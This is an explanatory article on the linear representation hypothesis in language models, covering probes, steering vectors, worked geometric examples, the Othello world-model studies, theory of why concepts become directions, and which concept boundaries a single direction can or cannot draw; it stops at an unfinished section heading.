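# What Linear Representations in Language Models Can and Cannot Express About Concepts

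## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which make up its internal state, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work assumes that a concept, such as "this text is French" or "this request is harmful", corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. If so, a researcher can detect the concept by measuring how far a state lies along the direction, and can strengthen or weaken it by moving the state forward or backward along it. Both operations take very little computation because each needs only a single list of numbers.

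The idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, but the phrase does not mean the same thing in all of them.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

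Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes roughly like this for a vector x entering a layer:

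x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The residual stream is the running vector that every block reads from and adds to. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus all updates so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which a model's components pass information across layers and positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

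An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token. Its 4,096 entries are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where lengths, angles and straight lines work as they do in two dimensions.

### Reading and pushing

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The projection of an activation h onto v is h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, which measures how far h extends along v.

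A linear probe turns such a measurement into a yes-or-no label. It has a list of weights w and a threshold t, and it labels the concept as present when w · h > t. The points where w · h = t form the probe's boundary, which is always flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 4,096.

Researchers use a steering vector v to change a model's activations as it runs. They replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the remaining layers continue from the altered activation. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a variant of this method. The researcher first measures the current amount of the concept, a = (h − b) · v, where b is a fixed offset, and then replaces h with h + (a′ − a)v. Adding αv shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas the variant gives every activation the same reading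 a′. Setting a′ = 0 removes the component along v.

To find v, a researcher usually collects examples with and without the concept (harmful and harmless prompts, say), records an activation for each, and looks for a direction that tells the two groups apart. The simplest recipe is the difference of means: average the activations in each group and subtract,

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average with the concept and μ₀ the average without it. The other standard recipe is logistic regression, which models the probability of the concept as σ(w · h + b), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

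### Six activations on paper

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and the concept were "this message is a complaint". In this made-up example, being a complaint adds (3, 1) to the activation, and each step of formality adds (1, 1). Three messages that are not complaints, with formality 0, 1 and 2, have the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Three complaints with the same levels of formality have the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3).

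The averages are (1, 1) for the ordinary messages and (4, 2) for the complaints, so the difference of means is d = (3, 1). Scoring an activation (x, y) along d means computing 3x + y. (Dividing by the length of d, √10, would give a unit direction, but it would rescale every score equally without changing how any message is classified.) The ordinary messages score 0, 4 and 8, and the complaints score 10, 14 and 18. A natural threshold is 9, the score of the midpoint between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), and it separates the two groups.

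Suppose a new message has activation (3.5, 1.5). Its score is 10.5 + 1.5 = 12, which is above 9, so the probe labels it a complaint. We can also steer by adding d to the activation of another message. An ordinary message at (0.5, 0.5) scores 2, and adding d moves it to (3.5, 1.5), the same point the probe labelled a complaint. Adding half of d moves it only to (2, 1), which scores 7 and is still below the threshold.

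The recovered vector matches the rule exactly because the groups are balanced. Each complaint has an ordinary partner of equal formality, and the subtraction cancels whatever the partners share. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this advantage of paired data. If the complaints had been more formal on average, d would have included some formality.

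### Why a probe can point somewhere else

Logistic regression gives a different direction on the same six points. When a flat boundary can separate two groups completely and nothing penalises large weights, the method converges on the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. Here the ordinary messages lie on the line y = x and the complaints on the parallel line y = x − 2, so the widest margin is measured along (1, −1), perpendicular to both lines. The corresponding score is x − y, with a threshold of 1. The angle between (1, −1) and (3, 1) is about 63 degrees.

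| Activation | What it is | 3x + y (threshold 9) | x − y (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | ordinary | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | ordinary | 8 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | complaint | 10 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | complaint | 14 | 2 |
| (5, 3) | complaint | 18 | 2 |
| (3.5, 1.5) | new complaint | 12 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | new, ordinary, very formal | 12, wrong | 0 |
| (2, 0) | new complaint, very informal | 6, wrong | 2 |

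Both rules label all six original messages correctly, but they disagree on messages that are more or less formal than those. Formality adds to the score along (3, 1) because the complaint and formality directions are not perpendicular, so a very formal ordinary message gets the same score as a real complaint. Researchers call this false signal interference. The weights (1, −1) are perpendicular to the formality direction, so formality does not change the score they produce.

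*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a weakness of logistic regression. When a second feature's direction overlaps with the direction along which the model represents truth, logistic regression finds a tilted direction instead of the truth direction. In the paper's experiments on Llama-2 models, difference-of-means probes classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and their directions had more causal influence on the models' outputs.

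Whether the tilt is a fault depends on the job. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, borrow two terms from neuroimaging for this. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the difference of means estimates it. The filter is the direction from which one can best read the concept off, and a linear probe estimates that. For a probe fitted by least squares the relation is

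filter ∝ Σ⁻¹ · pattern,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The inverse turns the filter away from directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. In the complaint example Σ has the rows (35/12, 17/12) and (17/12, 11/12), and Σ⁻¹ times (3, 1) comes to (2, −2), the same direction that logistic regression found. If activations varied equally in all directions, filter and pattern would coincide.

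Mixing up the two directions causes practical problems. Pushing the ordinary message at (1, 1) along the probe's direction by the length of d moves it to about (3.24, −1.24). By the rule that generated the data, that point is more than twice as much of a complaint as any real one, and its formality has dropped from 1 to about −3.5, far outside the range of the examples. Deleting along the probe's direction also goes wrong. Removing the (1, −1) component from all six activations leaves their positions along (1, 1) unchanged, so the sums x + y are still 0, 2 and 4 for ordinary messages and 4, 6 and 8 for complaints. A new probe could still pick up most of the difference. Removing the (3, 1) component instead makes the two groups identical. Fel and colleagues prove in general that only deletion along the pattern removes all the linearly readable information.

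In real models the gap can be much wider than 63 degrees. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models represent the ranking of conflicting instructions, compared directions in Llama-3.1-8B by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The difference of means and the logistic-regression direction had an average absolute similarity of 0.069, compared with about 0.01 for two typical random directions in 4,096 dimensions. They were nearly perpendicular, yet each separated the classes cleanly. Correcting the difference of means by Σ⁻¹ raised its similarity to the logistic-regression direction to only 0.296. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains that the corrected difference of means and logistic regression should in theory agree when the classes are balanced and normally distributed with the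 same covariance, so the real data, or the estimates from it, were presumably far from meeting these conditions. It is therefore imprecise to speak of "the" direction for a concept without saying how it was found.

### Several claims under one name

The six points also help distinguish the meanings of "linear". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three notions. The weakest is linear separability, which requires only that some flat boundary divides the cases. A concept direction is a stronger notion because changing the concept while holding everything else fixed must shift the activation by the same vector every time. The third is additive decomposition, in which the whole activation is a sum of contributions from its concepts. The complaint example satisfies all three because its rule is defined that way, but a real dataset might satisfy only linear separability.

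Researchers also disagree about how many concepts are represented as directions. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative, and argued that successful examples do little to support the strong form, however many there are, because researchers look for directions and the ones they find may not be typical of the rest of the network. Smith's main alternative is tacit knowledge. For example, a network that plays chess may move its knights correctly using many circuits and rules of thumb, without any vector that represents the rule for how knights move.

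The strong form is easy to test and already looks false as a universal claim, since some models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only "some" features, so, as Lee and colleagues complain, no counterexample can refute it. It is probably true, but someone who wants a probe for deception can learn very little about deception from it.

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew yet another line in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An influential earlier definition, which Olah had helped to write, called a representation linear if features correspond to directions. Olah came to think that this ran together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and argued that the second matters more. It consists of two properties:

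- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. The formal complaint at (5, 3) is (3, 1) for the complaint plus twice (1, 1) for the formality.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger or weaker instance of a feature is a longer or shorter copy of the same vector. A half-hearted complaint would contribute (1.5, 0.5).

A feature can be mathematically linear and still need several dimensions. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Scaling any one point traces a ray from the centre, and that ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday". A probe for Tuesday can therefore work well even though no single direction captures the day of the week. On this reading, the success of probes and steering vectors supports mathematical linearity but is much weaker evidence that features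 are one-dimensional.

A plain sum of vectors does not record their order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a small network that reverses sequences. If its state were just the sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7, the state would be the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. They therefore multiply each item's vector by a vector for its position before summing. When they approximated the states of small recurrent networks in this way and fed the approximations back in, the networks still produced the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time. For sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the same scheme accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in the states of three large language models. In this account the state is still a sum, but its terms represent pairings such as "actor as subject", since a direction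 for "actor" alone would not represent who did what to whom.

### Decodable or used

The claims so far don't address whether the model uses the direction. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, which is the step from input to activation, from its use, which is the step from activation to output. A successful probe shows that the concept is linearly readable from the activation. It is no evidence of use, since the probe would score equally well if no later layer used that information. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may well represent the applicant's gender, and a probe would then detect it, but this wouldn't show whether gender affects the model's decision. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the output.

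The survey builds this into a definition. Fix a model, a location inside it, a concept with a rule for labelling it, and a distribution of inputs. The model linearly represents the concept there if some weights W and offset b exist for which

average loss of (W · h + b, true label) ≤ ε,

where the loss scores the errors and ε is the tolerated amount of error. The model causally uses the representation if a specified intervention on h also produces the matching change in the output. That second test is perhaps a little generous, because a hard enough push may trigger behaviour that the model's own activations never would.

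A claim that a concept is a direction needs to name the model, layer, concept and data because results can change substantially when one of them changes. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the first labelling could have reported that the network does not represent the board linearly. The data matter as much. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of analogies of the "king is to queen" kind on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one. Results also vary by layer. For sentiment and toxicity, both probing and steering worked best in the middle layers and got worse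 towards the final layers.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. If the second coordinate in the complaint example is recorded in units a tenth the size, every y becomes 10y. The steering vector (3, 1) becomes (3, 10), while the probe weights (1, −1) must become (1, −0.1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two falls from 0.45 to 0.19, although the messages have not changed. A claim that a probe "agrees with" a steering vector therefore depends on the choice of coordinates and scale, which papers seldom state. That choice does not affect whether a probe separates two groups.

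The general hypothesis gives little guidance on using a direction for a particular concept. How far the method can go depends on which concept boundaries a single direction with a single threshold can draw. Where it cannot draw the right boundary, it also depends on what a learned classifier adds, either as a separate model or as a judgement trained into the weights.

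## Why do language models represent many concepts linearly?

The evidence for directions is older than large language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of an early kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". One can therefore answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing woman − man + king and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The model had learned from text alone, without labels for gender, so training seemed to produce this regularity by itself. But in the GloVe comparison that Lee and colleagues cite, the arithmetic failed on most questions of the larger test, BATS.

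### A board game with two sets of labels

The Othello network from the previous section makes a stronger case, partly because researchers first read it as a counterexample. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network was never shown the board or told the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because when the team removed all games with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02 per cent.

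Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The team drew the natural conclusion that the network tracks the board but stores it nonlinearly.

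Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes to 99 per cent, and probes using the new labels already reached 91 per cent at the earliest layer tested. In hindsight, the labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players and a legal move depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent. Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" picks out black discs on odd moves and white discs on even ones.

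The network also uses these directions. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the matching direction to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method. The board representation does not fully explain the predictions, however, because late in the game the network often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost identical probe accuracies. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, all learn the board layout when trained on the game.

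So the choice of concept can decide whether a representation looks linear, and a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is stored nonlinearly. This also makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because a researcher can answer a counterexample by redefining the concept. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which Newton's law of gravity uses. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly. Redefining the concept doesn't help a researcher who needs the original one. For example, someone who needs to know whether a disc is black can't tell from the "mine" direction without also knowing whose turn it is.

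### What the output layer asks for

Why should training produce directions at all? One line of theory starts from the last step of the model. Let h be the activation after the last layer, and let u(y) be a fixed output vector that the model has learned for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h · u(y)). Dividing one probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

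The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king", so the model's choice between two words is a linear readout of h by construction. This does not explain why the difference vector for "queen" and "king" should point the same way as the one for "woman" and "man".

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons. For the first, suppose that whenever a context leaves gender open, the female word is half as likely as the male word, whatever the topic. A model that has learned these odds must satisfy

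h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = h · (u(woman) − u(man)) = ln ½ ≈ −0.69

for every such context. The two difference vectors then have the same projection onto all these activations, so they can differ only in directions that none of the activations use. This argument works when concepts are independent of each other in the training text. Real text is not like that, since the odds of a woman are different for monarchs and for nurses.

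The second reason does not require the odds to match. In some contexts the gender is settled, so the probability of the wrong word should be zero. An exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds towards infinity and the difference vectors keep growing. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, is known to converge in this situation on the direction with the widest margin, as logistic regression did in the complaint example. That direction depends on the contexts' activations, which are the same for both word pairs, so both difference vectors turn towards it. If training also adjusts the activations, they line up with the output vectors too.

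The theorems cover a simplified part of training, in a model world where a few yes-or-no concepts fully determine each token. In simulations of that world with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the vectors for a concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. In Llama-2, contexts and output vectors matched clearly better for the same concept than for different ones, but less closely than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may not fit in one dimension. I think next-word training favours representing concepts as directions, to a degree that depends on the text.

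Another proposal addresses concepts such as truth, which have no obvious word pair. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), who argue from experiments on synthetic data that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones.

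### One concept, two vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show how the direction for reading a concept is related at the output layer to the direction for changing it, which the previous section treated separately. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, and suppose that all the difference vectors for gender point along one vector w. The log-odds of the female word over the male word are then a positive multiple of h · w, so w acts as a linear probe for gender. If French text were mostly about men, a probe fitted to detect gender could also pick up some French, but w would not.

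A steering vector v for gender must raise the gender reading without changing the readings of unrelated concepts such as language, so v · w_gender > 0 and v · w_language = 0. Suppose a vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional output vectors: king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The gender difference, w_gender, is (1, 0), and the English-to-French difference, w_language, is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both readings by 1, so it also makes the model more likely to output French words. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and doesn't change the language reading.

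Park and colleagues connect the two vectors by changing how one measures angles. Training constrains only the products h · u(y). These survive the kind of rescaling that changed the angles in the complaint example, so ordinary angles between output vectors have no special standing. The authors instead choose a causal inner product, a rule for measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. With this rule, the reading vector and the steering vector for a concept become the same vector. In ordinary coordinates the recipe is

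v = C⁻¹ w,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. For the four words above, C has the rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ¼), and C⁻¹ times (1, 0) is (4, −4), which points along (1, −1) as required. The recipe assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language says nothing about its gender.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and four language pairs, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Word pairs for the same concept shared a direction far more than random pairs did, except for the relation from a thing to its part. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not. Adding the gender steering vector after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

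Park and colleagues' finding that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, as the theory predicts, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. Golechha and Nandi (2024) raised this objection, as Lee and colleagues recount, and later work showed that the rescaling by C⁻¹ can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) adapted the framework to categories without a natural opposite, such as "animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the criticism to that paper and concludes that the predicted geometry turns up "practically everywhere".

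The objection is correct about perpendicularity, which should count as very little evidence. It does not apply to the shared directions, the Wikipedia test or the steering result, because a random vector would fail all three. A more practical limit is that the original framework needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, and it is unclear what such a pair would be for sycophancy or truthfulness.

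### How the directions line up in training

A theory of where training ends up does not show how close a real network gets. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve the whole course of training for a simple two-layer network without nonlinearities, on data with two concepts, shape (circle or square) and colour (red or blue). They compute the direction from circle to square separately for red and blue objects, and track the cosine similarity between the two directions. A value of 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours. The higher the value, the better a shape probe fitted on red objects works on blue ones.

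At the end of training the similarity is

(1 − √(n_x n_y)) / (1 + √(n_x n_y)).

Here n_x measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and n_y is the same ratio for the targets the network learns to produce. With n_x = 0.25 and n_y = 0.04, the square root is 0.1 and the similarity is about 0.82. If either ratio is zero, the similarity is exactly 1. A classifier with clean labels has n_y = 0, but next-word prediction does not, because the next word is only one of several that could have followed. We should therefore expect a language model's directions to be imperfect.

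The similarity also depends on the network's design. Small starting weights bring it close to 1 for a long stretch of training, though it may fall later. Yang and colleagues prove that two common types of nonlinearity never increase the similarity in very wide networks. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from the feed-forward block just before the activations they measured. The similarity rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, but probe accuracy on new cases improved by only about one percentage point on average.

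### Capitals and chief executives

Facts are a harder test than gender or plurals, because a relation such as "is the capital of" has many possible answers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map can stand in for everything a model does between reading a subject and naming the answer:

o ≈ W s + b,

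where s is the activation at the subject ("France") in a middle layer and o is the late activation from which the model produces the answer ("Paris"). They did not fit W to labelled answers. They measured how o responds to small changes in s, averaged the result over eight examples, and scaled it up by a constant. Then they counted how often the map gave the same answer as the full model for new subjects.

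For countries and capitals in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a linear map's predictions matched the model's 84 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched the model more than 6 per cent of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. A linear map worked for most subjects in 48 per cent of the 47 relations. The maps can also be inverted to edit the model's output. The inverted map for instruments gave a change to the activation for Miles Davis that made GPT-J continue with "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

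Even in the successful cases, "linear" means a whole matrix W, which takes many weighted sums of the subject's activation s, rather than a single direction. Word-vector arithmetic is the special case where W leaves s unchanged, so it adds the same offset to every subject. Hernandez and colleagues tested this simpler version, and it matched the model much less well.

Hernandez and colleagues guessed that models have a linear map for capitals but not for chief executives because the set of possible names is too large to encode linearly at one layer. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose results Lee and colleagues summarise, found that relations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B were more likely to have linear maps when their subjects and answers often occurred together in the training text. This is a correlation, and nobody has shown that frequency is the cause or the only cause. *Predicting Linear Relational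 Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) suggests an intermediate step called subject enrichment, in which early layers attach facts to a name before the model processes the relation. A measure of this enrichment predicted which relations had good linear maps in seven models, even after the analysis controlled for how common the answer tokens were and how many subjects shared an answer.

The failures may also partly reflect the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on many subjects, instead of deriving a map from a few examples, and tested them on subjects left out of training. For relations about companies, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.58, on a scale where always ranking the right answer first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5. That average covers several company relations, so it doesn't show that a linear probe can read out chief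 executives. Nor does a trained probe show that the model retrieves the answer linearly, which is what Hernandez and colleagues were testing. But the result suggests that failing to derive a map from a few examples is poor evidence that the information isn't linearly represented.

### The theory is about the last layer

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues and of Park and colleagues depend on the product h · u(y), which exists only at the output. Most of the best experimental evidence comes from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They also note that researchers have found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer, where the theory should apply best. Citing these theorems is therefore not enough to justify a middle-layer probe.

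The exact solutions of Yang and colleagues cover hidden layers, but they don't close the gap. In their deep linear network, the similarity either rises or falls steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer, so it cannot peak in the middle.

Hernandez and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the decline in late layers. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the linear map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then abruptly stopped working. When they removed the words between the athlete and the sport, so that the sport was the next word, the map kept improving in later layers. Late layers seem to replace facts about the subject with information about the next word. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may be linear because each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream, which makes information stored along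 directions the easiest to extract. They left a full explanation to future work, and Lee and colleagues still list the question as open.

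## Which boundaries can a single direction draw?

A linear probe labels a concept as present when w · h > t, so the activations it accepts form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Most of what a single direction can't do follows from one property of half-spaces. If a probe accepts two activations p and q, it also accepts the point halfway between them, because the score there is the average of two scores that are both above t:

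w · (p + q)/2 = (w · p + w · q)/2 > t.

Any weighted average of accepted activations is also accepted, and the same holds for rejected ones. So if some weighted average of the positive examples equals some weighted average of the negative examples, no choice of w and t can separate the two groups. For a finite set of examples, a flat boundary can separate them whenever no two such averages coincide.

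### Polite but not servile

Suppose a direction measures how polite a reply is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Replies below 3 are rude, replies above 7 are servile, and a company wants to detect the ones in between. A linear probe that rejects a rude reply at 1 and a servile reply at 9 must also reject a reply at their average, 5, which is in the middle of the range the company wants to detect.

Two thresholds on the same direction, at 3 and 7, would mark out the band exactly. One threshold is enough if the probe can use both the reading s and its square as coordinates. The product (s − 3)(7 − s) is positive only when s is between 3 and 7, and multiplying it out gives the rule 10s − s² > 21. The replies at 1, 5 and 9 score 9, 25 and 9, so only the reply at 5 passes. Because 10s − s² is a weighted sum of s and s², the rule is a linear probe on those two coordinates.

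Steering by a fixed amount can move some replies into a target band and others out of it. If replies should be near 5 on the politeness direction, adding 4 moves a rude reply from 1 to 5, but it also moves a reply already at 5 to 9.

A real model might also store servility along a separate direction. A probe could then give politeness a positive weight and servility a negative one, and a flat boundary might be enough. Whether a concept forms a band therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

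### Truth and negation

A harder case involves two yes-or-no properties of a sentence. Let a be 1 if the sentence's core claim is false, and b be 1 if the sentence is negated. Together, a and b determine whether the sentence is true.

| Sentence | a | b | Truth of the sentence | a × b | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0 | 0 | true | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in Spain | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | 1 |
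| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | false | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | 1 | true | 1 | 0 |

The sentence is false when exactly one of the two properties holds, a condition called exclusive-or (XOR). It is true when both or neither hold.

Suppose a probe on a and b, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, accepts only the false sentences. The four rows of the table then require

0 ≤ t

w₁ > t

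w₂ > t

w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. Reversing the signs gives the same contradiction for a probe that accepts only the true sentences. Both probes fail because the two true sentences have the same midpoint as the two false ones, (½, ½). A flat boundary can get at most three of the four right. The rule a + b > ½, for instance, is wrong only about "Paris is not in Spain".

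Limits of this kind have been familiar since the 1960s. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) worked on a theory of which properties a weighted sum can recognise.

The contradiction disappears if the product ab becomes a third coordinate. The points are now (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the last point no longer lies in the same plane as the other three. The score a + b − 2ab is 1 for the false sentences and 0 for the true ones, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them.

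A feed-forward block can supply the missing coordinate with a single neuron. One common kind of neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. If the sum is a + b − 1, the neuron outputs 1 when both properties hold and 0 otherwise, which is ab. A linear probe might therefore fail on one layer and succeed on the next, even though the second layer contains no new information.

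The neuron does need clean inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish properties that are merely linearly separable from properties whose readings are always within a small error ε of 0 or 1. If each reading is off by at most 0.1, the neuron's output is off by at most 0.2. Linear separability alone gives no such bound, because positive and negative cases can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some linearly separable properties a and b, no single feed-forward block can make "a and b" linearly separable. A probe can succeed on a property that is merely separable, so its success is weaker evidence than it seems that later layers can compute with the concept.

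### Several kinds under one name

Many concepts that people want to detect are unions of dissimilar kinds. "Harmful request" covers weapons, fraud and malware, which have little in common apart from the harm. Suppose that in two dimensions the weapons requests are near (3, 0), the fraud requests near (0, 3) and the malware requests near (−3, −3), with harmless requests near (0, 0). The three harmful kinds average to (0, 0), so a half-space that contains all three can't exclude the harmless requests.

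Three flat boundaries can separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones. The harmless requests satisfy x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and −x − y ≤ 1, which together define a triangle, and each kind of harmful request violates one of these conditions. An intersection of half-spaces like this is called a polytope (strictly, a polyhedron if it extends to infinity). The detector computes three scores and flags a request if any score exceeds its threshold. Some researchers have also used this design when training models for safety.

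With more dimensions, a single direction can capture some unions. If each of the three kinds of harm had its own perpendicular direction, with readings of 0 or 1, the rule x + y + z > ½ would catch all three. This approach can fail when readings are graded. Suppose a request counts as harmful when any one reading exceeds 0.8. The requests (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9) are all harmful, but their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), is harmless. Any threshold along a single direction that catches all three requests also catches their average, so it can't separate a strong sign of any one kind of harm from faint traces of all three.

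When readings are graded rather than simply true or false, even "and" can require a boundary with a corner, which a single direction can't draw. Suppose a reply is good when its readings for politeness and accuracy both exceed 0.5. Replies at (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4) are then both bad, but their average, (0.7, 0.7), is good. A straight boundary with both bad replies on one side would put their average on that side too.

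Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, bases a theory of concepts on this geometry. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", is a half-space with its own threshold, and a concept such as "bird" is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. Combining two concepts with "and" gives another intersection of half-spaces, but combining them with "or" gives a union, which usually can't be written that way, so Xiong has to approximate it.

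At the output layer, a token y is the model's top prediction when h · u(y) is larger than h · u(y′) for every other token y′, where h is the activation and u(y) is the token's output vector. Each comparison defines a half-space, so the activations for which "dog" is the top prediction form a polytope with up to one face for every other token in the vocabulary. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines a concept as one of these polytopes and a category, such as "pet", as a union of them.

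Any two cells are linearly separable, since the difference between their output vectors gives a suitable direction. Two categories may not be, and Ma and Wolfinger give a condition for separability that can be checked by linear programming. A single direction also can't separate "dog" from everything else if the "dog" cell has more than one face. The direction from "cat" to "dog" only distinguishes between those two words, which isn't enough to define a dog.

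### Do models compute exclusive-ors anyway?

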